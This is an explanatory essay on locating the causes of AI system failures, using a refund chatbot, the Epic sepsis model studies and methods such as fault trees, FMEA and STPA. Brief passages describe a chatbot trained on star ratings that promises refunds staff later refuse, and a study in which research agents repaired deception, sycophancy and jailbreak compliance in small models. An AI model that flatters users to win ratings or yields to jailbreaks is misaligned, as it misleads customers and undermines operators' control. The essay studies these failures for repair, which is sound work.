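# Explaining AI system failures by their components and processes

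## What it means to explain a failure by its parts

Explaining an AI system's failure by its components and processes means finding which part, or which relation between parts, produced the bad outcome, and by what steps. The approach comes from biology and medicine, where researchers explain a heartbeat or a disease by what organs, cells and molecules do. Philosophers of science have spent decades working out what such explanations require. Comparing only the system's inputs and outputs takes less work, but engineers usually need to look inside the system to repair it, because they have to change something specific.

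Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that answers questions about orders. A customer bought headphones 40 days ago and asks whether she can still return them for a refund. The shop's limit is 30 days, but the chatbot replies that she has 60 days and can still return them.

At least four parts could be at fault, and the customer would see the same sentence in each case. A search program called the retriever looks through the shop's documents and picks a page to go with the question. It may have picked last year's policy page, with its 60-day limit. Another program then combines the shop's standing instructions, the page and the question into the prompt, the text that goes into the language model. It may have cut the page off before the line with the limit. The language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). It may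 have received the right page and still assigned 60 the highest probability, perhaps because many shops in its training data allow 60 days. Finally, the sampling code, which draws the next token from those probabilities, may have drawn an unlikely one.

Engineering teams use the same terms for different things, so this section defines them first. The *AI system* is everything that turns a user's request into an outcome: the model, the software and hardware that serve it, its instructions, tools and data, and the people who operate it. The *model* is only the trained network inside that system. A *component* is a part that someone can replace, alter or remove while holding the rest fixed, so the policy page and the retriever are both components. A *learned component* gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a programmer. The language model is one, and the retriever often is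 too. A *process* is an activity by which components produce, prevent or maintain a behaviour, such as serving a request, monitoring, training, or the nightly job that copies new policy pages into the search index. A *failure* is an outcome that departs from what the system was supposed to do, and a *fault* is the condition, in a component or in the relation between components, that leads to it. The wrong reply is a failure. The outdated page in the index would be a fault, and it could cause no failure for months until someone asked about refunds.

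### Mechanisms and interventions

An explanation by parts describes a *mechanism*. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. In one of their examples, a neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues want a description to include both. They hold, for example, that pneumonia disappears because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. If one draws a mechanism as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain the change, and an arrow whose activity nobody can name is a gap in the explanation.

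Explaining a failure by its parts requires showing how those parts produced it, as well as naming them. Suppose an incident report reads "retriever returned old page, chatbot gave wrong limit". It names two components but omits whether the old page caused the wrong answer. The model may have copied the wrong limit, 60, from the page, or it may have ignored the page and produced 60 from patterns learned in training, in which case an up-to-date page would not change the answer.

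Machamer and colleagues confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the approach to neural networks ("XAI" is explainable AI). Much of the procedure comes from the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* classes its main methods as reverse engineering. *Decomposition* divides the system into components and the operations they perform. An investigator guesses at both lists first and corrects them along the way. For the refund question, the operations might be finding the current policy, finding the purchase date, counting the days, comparing that number with the policy's limit, and phrasing a reply. The components are the index, the retriever, the prompt builder, the model and the sampling code. *Localisation*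 then matches the lists by showing which component performs a given operation or carries a given fault. *Recomposition*, which Rabiza treats as optional, reassembles the parts in a model of the whole. With good logs, an engineer can do this almost literally by loading the recorded page with the same prompt, model version and random seed, and checking whether the 60-day reply comes back.

Problems tend to start with localisation, because operations and components may not match one to one. For example, both the retriever and the model can perform the operation "find the current policy". The model has a rough knowledge of shop policies from its training and can supply a limit when the search returns nothing useful, so a correct answer does not prove that the retriever works.

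To show that a part matters, one has to change it. In James Woodward's philosophical theory of causation, as Millière and Buckner (2024) describe it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, while all other variables in the system stay fixed. In a pipeline where the retriever affects the reply only through the page it adds to the prompt, the retriever is not a direct cause of the reply. If an engineer swaps the retriever but forces the same page into the prompt, the reply stays the same.

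The clause about probability matters too, because sampling is random. Suppose the right page is in the prompt and the model gives "30" a probability of 95% and "60" a probability of 5%. The sampling code has a setting called temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before the code turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and higher values shrink the differences between them. If someone has set it to 2, the odds of 19 to 1 shrink to their square root, about 4.4 to 1, and the chatbot gives the wrong limit in roughly 19% of runs. Setting the temperature back to 1, with everything else fixed, lowers that rate to 5%, so temperature passes Woodward's test. A single rerun would probably have missed this effect, because the chatbot gives the right limit in about four runs in five even at a temperature of 2.

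This intervention has two common forms. A *substitution test* replaces one component with a known-good version and checks whether the failure disappears. An *ablation* removes or neutralises a part, such as a line of the prompt or a single neuron, to measure what changes.

Such tests find causes, and a failure usually has more causes than faults. Replacing the model with one that gives "30" a probability of 99.9%, while leaving the temperature at 2, lowers the error rate from 19% to about 3%, so the model was also a cause. Whether the model or the temperature setting was *at fault* depends on what each was supposed to do, which we can't learn by intervening on them.

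### Rooms and cubicles

An engineer can hold everything else in a software system fixed for one run. Whether the result still applies next week, with a reworded prompt and a newer page, depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described systems whose parts affect one another only weakly. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on applying his ideas to societies, starts from the ideal case of a decomposable system, whose behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. Real systems are at best *nearly decomposable*, which means that interactions within each component are much stronger than interactions between components.

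Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After some hours, each room has an even temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After some days, the whole building is at one temperature.

A small version with invented numbers shows why. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, room B has B1 and B2, and each entry below is the coupling between two cubicles, per hour:

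| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Each cubicle's temperature changes at a rate equal to the sum of its temperature differences from the other cubicles, each multiplied by the coupling between the two: dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ). The difference between two cubicles in the same room therefore decays at 2 × (1 + 0.01) = 2.02 per hour and halves every 21 minutes. The difference between the two rooms' averages decays at 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 per hour and takes 17 hours to halve. If A1 and A2 start at 30 and 10 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 15 and 5, then after three hours both cubicles in room A are at about 19.4 degrees and both in room B are at about 10.6. After three days the rooms are still half a degree apart.

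Simon concluded that, in systems of this kind, each component behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior. For example, someone in room A needs to know the average temperature of room B but nothing about its cubicles.

If the coupling between rooms rises from 0.01 to 0.5, temperature differences within a room halve every 14 minutes and differences between rooms every 21. The floor plan still has the same walls, but a thermometer reading in A1 now depends nearly as much on room B as on A2.

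Explanation by parts depends on weak coupling between the parts, because it relies on applying results from one setting to another. An engineer tests a component alone and assumes that it behaves the same way in the full system, or replaces it in one configuration and assumes that the result holds in the next. When the parts are weakly coupled, both assumptions are roughly true. Under strong coupling, the tests still give results, but each result describes only one combination of parts, and the failure can't be attributed to any single part.

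The refund chatbot's components are coupled to different degrees. The retriever and the sampling code barely interact, but developers who have spent months rewording a prompt until it works as intended with one particular model have coupled the two about as tightly as cubicles in the same room. Simon found a similar exception in economies, where most sectors deal with only a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them. A language model is in something like the same position, since almost everything the other components produce passes through it.

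The parts may also not nest neatly inside a single system. *Complex systems* points out that labour unions and business lobbies shape what a government does without being contained in it, and that they have roles in other systems as well. Similarly, the policy page belongs both to the chatbot's index and to the legal department, whose staff rewrite it for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because complex things evolve much faster from stable sub-assemblies. Programmers create the same property deliberately by giving each module a narrow interface. Training adjusts a neural network's weights together and gives us neither of these reasons to expect near decomposability, so it is an open question whether such networks have parts in this sense.

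### Broken parts and parts that work as trained

The 60-day page could have ended up in the prompt in two different ways. In one, the nightly job that copies new pages into the index crashed in March and nobody noticed. In the other, the job runs perfectly, and the index holds both policies because customers who bought last year still have the old terms. The retriever was trained to return the passage closest in meaning to the question. The old page has a chatty style, so it resembles customers' questions more than the new page, which lawyers wrote. The retriever therefore returns the old page even though nothing has broken.

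Philosophers of medicine have argued over the same distinction. Mauro Nervi started the dispute with a 2010 paper that, according to Etxeberria's *Biological Organization and Pathology* (2016), distinguished the "malfunction of a mechanism" from the "mechanism of malfunction". Nervi held that physicians often study a disease in its own right, as a chain of events from first cause to outcome. They describe the types of diabetes this way so they can interrupt the chain at the best point. Moghaddam-Taaheri replied in 2011 that it is more practical to see a disease as a normal mechanism that has broken, and that drug developers work this way.

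Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, goes further and denies that there are mechanisms for diseases at all. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts receptors in the muscles, and the patient becomes paralysed. Garson argues that the receptors are a mechanism for contracting muscles, and that paralysis results when something stops them from doing so. His reason is that a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, so it is more efficient for researchers to learn the few working mechanisms and derive the many disorders from them. For example, someone who knows how the neural tube folds in an embryo can explain anencephaly by a failure at one end of the tube, and can then ask what a failure at the other end would do.

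This is good advice for the crashed copying job, because the engineer knows the job's steps and can look for the one that failed. The engineer can also use that knowledge to predict other failures. For example, if no page has reached the index since March, the chatbot is probably quoting old delivery prices too.

The advice is much less useful for the retriever, because there is no separate account of normal working from which the failure deviates. The same ranking by similarity finds the right page for nine questions and the wrong one for the tenth. Garson allows for diseases that researchers trace to a cause before they know which mechanism it disrupts, as happened with prions, and he would have them speak of the breakdown of an unknown mechanism. But nothing in the retriever broke down. Nervi's category fits better, and so does a remark by Gross, who replied to both sides in *What Systems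 Biology Can Tell Us about Disease* (2011). Etxeberria quotes him on metabolic syndrome, where in some cases "there is no component in the system that is actually broken" and the network has settled into a new behaviour.

An engineer can still repair a system in which no part is broken. *Difference making, explanatory relevance, and mechanistic models* recommends separating the features that make a difference only to the malfunction from those that also make a difference to normal working, and gives repair as one of the reasons. Ranking by similarity makes a difference to both, so removing it would eliminate the wrong refund answers along with most of the right ones. The lack of a date filter, which would have kept last year's terms from reaching this year's customers, affects little besides the failure.

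Garson cautions that something can fail to work because of its surroundings, without being broken itself. An unplugged blender, for example, cannot blend, but it is not broken. A language model that receives the 60-day page and faithfully answers "60 days" is in much the same position, so an investigator who retrains it is repairing the wrong part.

### Malfunction without a specification

On Garson's account, a mechanism can break only because it has a function, something it is for. A programmer wrote down what the copying job is for, but nobody wrote down which page the retriever should return for every possible question, or what the model should reply. Developers who could do that would have had little need for training. *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017) argues that an organism is in a pathological state only if something has gone wrong for it from a purely biological point of view.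 If that is right, medicine has a criterion that can't be applied to a retriever, because nothing goes wrong for the retriever itself.

The standard has to come from elsewhere, and the theories of function that Garson reviews suggest three possible sources. Some define a part's function by what it was designed to do, some by what it was selected for in the past, and one, which he rejects, by the interests of whoever is studying the system. For a learned component, these roughly correspond to the designer's intention, the training objective and the user's need.

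The law, the developers' intentions and the model's training can all conflict in one customer's case. Suppose her headphones are faulty, and the law where she lives gives buyers of faulty goods a remedy for two years. The developers want the chatbot to state the 30-day policy and leave everything else to staff. They trained the model with a *reward signal*, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less, computed from the star ratings customers left after each chat.

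| Reply on day 40 | Designer's intention | Training objective | User's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal, because the 30 days are over | Met | Missed: refusals earn low ratings | Missed: she gives up a valid claim |
| A promise of a full refund | Missed | Met: promises earn the highest ratings | Missed: staff later turn her down |
| No refund under the 30-day policy, but a pointer to the two-year remedy | Missed: a matter for staff | Partly met: middling ratings | Met |

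Suppose the chatbot promises the refund. The model has malfunctioned if it is judged by the designer's intention. If it is judged by the training objective, it has worked exactly as trained, and the fault lies in the reward signal, which was based on star ratings instead of correct answers. If the chatbot refuses, it does what the designer intended, but the refusal is still a failure when judged by the customer's need. The fault then lies in the developers' instructions, which the model followed. Which component is at fault depends on the standard chosen, even though the facts about each reply stay the same.

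None of the three is safe to use alone. Developers intended something for the chatbot as a whole but had no plans for the parts of the network, whose roles, as Rabiza notes, designers frequently fail to anticipate. The training objective is the most exact because it is a number, but it counts any behaviour that scores well as working, so it rules out some failures by definition. It also reflects past conditions, so a model whose ratings date from before the change of policy may satisfy its objective perfectly and still misinform every customer today. Etxeberria reports a similar complaint about theories that define function by past selection, which is that they judge an organism by the conditions its ancestors lived in.

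The user's need is closest to the reason people investigate a failure, but it is unclear whose need counts. A customer seeking a refund the shop doesn't owe him needs a gullible chatbot. Garson raises the same objection to theories that define function by the observer's interests. Under such a theory, aliens who planned to poison humanity could correctly say that the function of human lungs is to carry toxic gas into the blood.

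One way around the problem is to judge a system only against what is typical. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defined disease as functioning below the statistical norm for organisms of the same age and sex, and an engineer can likewise compare this month's chatbot with last month's. If the share of correct refund answers has dropped from 96% to 88%, something has probably gone wrong. This comparison detects such drops well enough, but somebody had to decide which answers were correct before counting them, and it misses any failing that every version shares.

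When a failure has harmed someone, it seems best to judge the whole system by what its designers intended and its users needed, noting any conflict between them, and to use the training objective only to diagnose the cause. A component that misses its own objective needs repair or better training. If it meets that objective but the system still fails its users, the component needs a different objective, and more training on the old one would probably make the failure more frequent.

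## Describing the failure without opening the system

Once investigators have agreed on what counts as a failure, they need to say exactly where it happens and where it doesn't. For example, suppose that since March a chatbot has given the wrong refund limit to customers who ask casually and the right one to customers who ask formally, while in February it gave everyone the right limit. This description is more useful than "the chatbot gets refunds wrong" because whatever causes the failure must differ between the cases that fail and those that don't. Each comparison therefore rules out some possible causes before anyone looks inside the system.

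Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 refund answers by hand, find 120 wrong, and sort them by how the customer phrased the question. (All figures for the shop are invented.)

| Phrasing | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 300 | 108 | 36% |
| Formal | 700 | 12 | 2% |

If the copying job had crashed and left only last year's page in the index, both groups would have been told "60 days" about equally often. The difference between the groups counts against that explanation and suggests that the failure depends on wording, but it doesn't show which component is responsible. The retriever may be picking the chatty old page, or the language model may be receiving the right page and mishandling casual questions.

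Breakdowns by subgroup also produce false leads. If staff sort the answers in twenty ways, they should expect about one to show a difference at the usual 5% significance level by luck. A gap of 36% against 2% is too wide to be luck, but a narrower one needs checking on new questions.

### Old versions and small releases

If the failure is recent, the team can run the same stored questions through last month's chatbot and this month's. Say the old version gets 40 of the 1,000 wrong and the new one 120. Both fail on 30 questions, only the old one fails on 10, and only the new one fails on 90, which are the ones to study. Each question needs several runs per version because sampling is random.

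A *staged release* makes the comparison on live traffic. The team gives the new version to a small share of users, such as 5%, chosen at random so that a sale or a postal strike affects both groups alike. If customers ask 1,000 refund questions a day, the new version answers 50 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 12%, the team needs about 130 answers from the new version, which takes less than three days. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes nearly 3,900 answers, or eleven weeks. Few teams wait that long, so small faults tend to go undetected.

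A *rollback* returns everyone to the old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update to its GPT-4o model. At the shop it would remove 90 errors and bring back 10. A rollback is also a substitution test, but it replaces everything the release changed at once, often including the prompt, the model and the index.

All of these methods depend on a check that detects the failure. Anthropic's own evaluations missed faults in 2025 while users were complaining about them.

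### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have used these methods on a sepsis model that most of them could not inspect. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that uses a patient's record to compute a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Epic kept the details proprietary, and each hospital chose the score at which the software would alert staff.

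Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

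The researchers also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. It does, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The threshold they used, six, is also within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended, as *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes.

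Other studies compared the model across hospitals and over time. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts rose sharply across 24 hospitals, as Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%. Nearly all the variation between results therefore reflects real differences between settings, so a hospital can't learn much from the average about how the model would perform on its own patients.

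The most informative contrast was within each patient's stay. Kamran and colleagues took 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the same model three times, each time ignoring predictions after a different moment:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
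| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00, the score passes 6 at 10:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 11:00. That alert counts as a success in the second row but as a miss in the third, because the doctor already knew. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) appeared before the patient met the criteria. Before those signs appeared, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

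### Three explanations for the missed cases

Strong evidence shows that, at Michigan, the model misses most cases until doctors act. At least three explanations fit this finding, and they would require different repairs.

One possible cause is that the patient's record still contains too little information. At the first sign of treatment, the median sepsis patient had 22 clinical orders on file, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. If this is the cause, the hospital should take blood samples and vital signs earlier, and the model can stay as it is.

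Another is the training label, the outcome Epic trained the model to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says Epic identified sepsis by billing codes and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. A model that fits this label well will predict when clinicians notice sepsis. More data won't fix that, so Epic would have to define a better label and retrain the model.

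The last concerns the inputs, which included antibiotics. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, says she suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The repair for this is to remove those inputs or to train only on data from before treatment.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate the first explanation from the last. They sorted the sepsis cases into five groups by how many orders were on file, and the model did worse before treatment in every group, so sparse records can't be the only cause. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off back to the first sign of treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Since the simple model didn't use doctors' orders, much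 of the drop probably comes from predicting earlier with less information. The rest may come from Epic's inputs, though the two models differ in other ways too. The researchers settle on a combination of explanations.

Someone who can run Epic's model could go further by deleting the antibiotic orders from stored records and recomputing the scores. This input ablation doesn't require access to the weights. But it would reveal nothing about the label, which Epic used to train the model and which is not one of its inputs.

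### What Epic changed

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which replaces the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, as its label. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis.

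False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version silently, the most cautious form of staged release. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters at one Massachusetts health system, and clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and did not fall when the researchers dropped predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before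 the first lactate test. Their measure of precision rose under this last restriction, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed, so it is hard to say how much this version's predictions still depend on what doctors already suspect.

The new version is clearly better, but nobody can tell from these comparisons which change improved it. Epic changed the algorithm, the label and the source of the training data together, and all four systems in the 2026 comparison had tuned the model locally. The new label also depends on doctors, since researchers and hospitals usually compute Sepsis-3 from orders for cultures and antibiotics. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read eight real cases would have started antibiotics on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, so a model can predict the new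 label well and still be late.

### Is it worth looking inside?

Epic's first model was small enough for an engineer to read its weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this approach is hopeless for the largest models. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network from its neurons and the circuits they form. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If that much compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Such a summary leaves out the many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather work as meteorologists do,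 who forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

The argument is strong against a complete account of a model, but an investigator rarely needs one. To explain why the chatbot answered 60 when one customer asked casually and 30 when another asked formally, the investigator has to find what differed between the two runs, and the answer may well fit in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter patterns of activity spread over many neurons. This method still requires opening the system, but it works with larger parts of the network.

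The main reason to look inside a system is that past inputs and outputs can't show which repair will last when conditions change. Suppose two sepsis models both alert at a score of 6. Both give 4 points for fever, but Model A gives another 4 for an antibiotic order, while Model B gives another 4 for low blood pressure. If doctors have always ordered antibiotics exactly when blood pressure fell, the models give every patient on record the same score, and no study of those records can tell them apart. If the hospital then turns on the alerts and doctors start waiting for one before ordering antibiotics, Model B works as before, but Model A never alerts because its score can't exceed 4 without an antibiotic order.

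A tester could still tell the two apart from outside by making up a patient with fever, low blood pressure and no antibiotics. But the tester would probably think of that patient only after suspecting that the model relies on antibiotic orders. This is easy with three possible inputs, but a language model accepts any text, so a tester who has no idea how it works has little to guide the search.

### Repair without explanation

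Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best test so far of whether a failure must be diagnosed before it can be repaired, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, and had them repair ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

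For each misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The agent's briefing described the behaviour and gave the model's starting scores, but did not explain what inside the model caused the behaviour. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

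On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.80 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33 but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving the score on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

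The top-ranked method did better than the untreated model on a hidden benchmark for all ten misbehaviours. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all the multi-turn audits, in which an automated tester tries to provoke the behaviour. On the seven misbehaviours for which 28 human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

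Most of these repairs did not require knowing where in the network the failure arose. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For jailbreaks, however, the agents combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. The agents did not have to find this direction themselves because they had read about it in the literature.

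These results weaken the claim that a repair without an explanation won't last. The repairs survived new tests, longer conversations and larger models, but only when the agents had optimised several benchmarks at once, so varied testing seems to partly substitute for a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could plausibly undo them. Their agents also can't start on a failure until someone has written a benchmark for it.

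They also need the benchmark to be right. If someone had asked such agents to improve Epic's first model against its original label, they would probably have produced a better predictor of doctors' orders, with excellent scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of outcome in automated safety research, where compelling results contain a serious undetected error and leave everyone confident.

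Evidence from outside the system is enough to detect a failure, estimate how often it happens under present conditions, and decide to roll back. It can even be enough to make a repair, if good tests exist and the system will continue to operate in conditions like those tested. It is not enough to choose between repairs that fit the same record equally well, or to guarantee that one of them will still work after users, data or working practices change. A hospital could reasonably switch off Epic's alerts based on an AUC of 0.47, but the engineers who had to build a replacement needed to know about the label and the inputs.

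## Drawing the system and choosing its boundaries

Before investigators examine a failed system, they need to draw it, with boxes for the components and arrows for what each component passes to the next. If they leave a component out, they won't test it or identify it as a cause of the failure.

A practical way to make the drawing is to follow one request from the customer's message to the outcome, write down everything that handles it, and then add whatever can change those things. Suppose the shop has now given its chatbot a tool that pays refunds, and that staff must approve any payment above €100. The list might look like this:

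| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Request router | The customer's message | The message, to one of several servers |
| Conversation history | Earlier messages | A full or shortened transcript |
| Retrieval | The question | A policy page |
| System prompt | Edits by staff | The shop's standing instructions |
| Tokenizer | The assembled text | Numbered tokens |
| Model weights | Tokens | A score for every possible next token |
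| Compiler | The model's arithmetic, as code | Instructions for the chips |
| Hardware | Those instructions | The computed numbers |
| Sampling code | The scores | One token at a time |
| Tools | A command written by the model | An order record or a payment |
| Filters | A draft reply or command | The same text, or a block |
| Release checks | A new version of any part above | Permission to go live |
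| Operators | Alarms, complaints, large refunds | Approvals, edits, rollbacks |

The weights are learned, and the retriever and the filters often are too. People wrote most of the rest.

The boxes at both ends of an arrow must use the same format and interpret it the same way, so the connection can fail even when both boxes work. If the order tool returns a purchase date as 04/03, meaning 4 March, and the model reads it as 3 April, the customer appears to have an extra month to return her headphones. Engineers who tested the tool and the model separately would find no fault in either.

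The drawing also needs a boundary. Suppose the chatbot quotes last year's 60-day limit again. An investigator who draws the boundary around the model finds that it copied the number correctly from its prompt. If the boundary includes all the software, the investigator traces the error to the retriever, which picked the old page. If it includes the whole shop, the investigator traces the error to the legal department, which publishes new terms without telling the engineers who maintain the index. All three findings are correct, but an investigator can't find causes outside the boundary because they treat everything there as given.

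When the boundary is wide, evidence about the outer parts is usually weaker because they are harder to test. An engineer can rerun a request a hundred times with a different page, but nobody can repeat a year of the legal department's work with one thing changed. It still seems better to start with a boundary that includes everyone who can change a component, because if investigators never get to some parts, they will at least know which ones they skipped.

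### Three ways to search the drawing

A *fault tree* works backwards from the bad outcome. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. For the shop, the top of the tree is "the chatbot pays a refund the shop doesn't owe". This happens only if the model orders a wrong refund and the filter lets it through, so an AND gate joins those two events. Under the first event, an OR gate joins three possible causes. Suppose the page is outdated in 2% of requests, the model misreads the date in 1%, and it misapplies correct information in 0.5%. At least one of these happens in about 3.5% of requests. If the filter misses one wrong refund in ten, the shop wrongly pays in 0.35% of requests.

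The multiplication assumes that the filter's misses are independent of the model's mistakes. If the filter looks up the limit in the same index, it will approve every refund that an outdated page produces, and the rate rises sixfold, to about 2.1%. A fault tree can include a shared cause like this one, but only if the engineer knows to draw it.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the engineer lists the ways each component can fail and works forwards from each failure to its effects. Many teams then score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. An outdated page might score 6 for severity, 5 for frequency and, because the reply looks normal, 8 for difficulty of detection, which gives 240. An order lookup that times out might score 3, 6 and 2, which gives 36, so the team would work on the index first.

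Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) makes engineers think about parts they would otherwise ignore, but they examine the parts one at a time and tend to miss failures that involve combinations. FMEA also requires a finite list of failure modes for each part. Engineers can write that list for a valve, which can stick open or shut, but not for a language model, which can write any text.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to cover accidents that the older methods tend to miss. It treats safety as a problem of control. In a control loop, a controller gives commands to a process, gets feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its picture of the state the process is in. The chatbot controls payments, and the staff control the chatbot. The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways:

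| Unsafe control action | Example for the command "pay refund" |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer with a valid claim gets nothing |
| Given when it causes harm | A customer past the deadline gets paid |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The chatbot pays before the returned parcel arrives |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Staff waive the deadline during a postal strike, and the waiver outlasts the strike |

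For each unsafe action, the analyst then looks for circumstances that would lead the controller to take it. These include a broken part, late or missing feedback, a wrong process model, and two controllers that each leave a job to the other.

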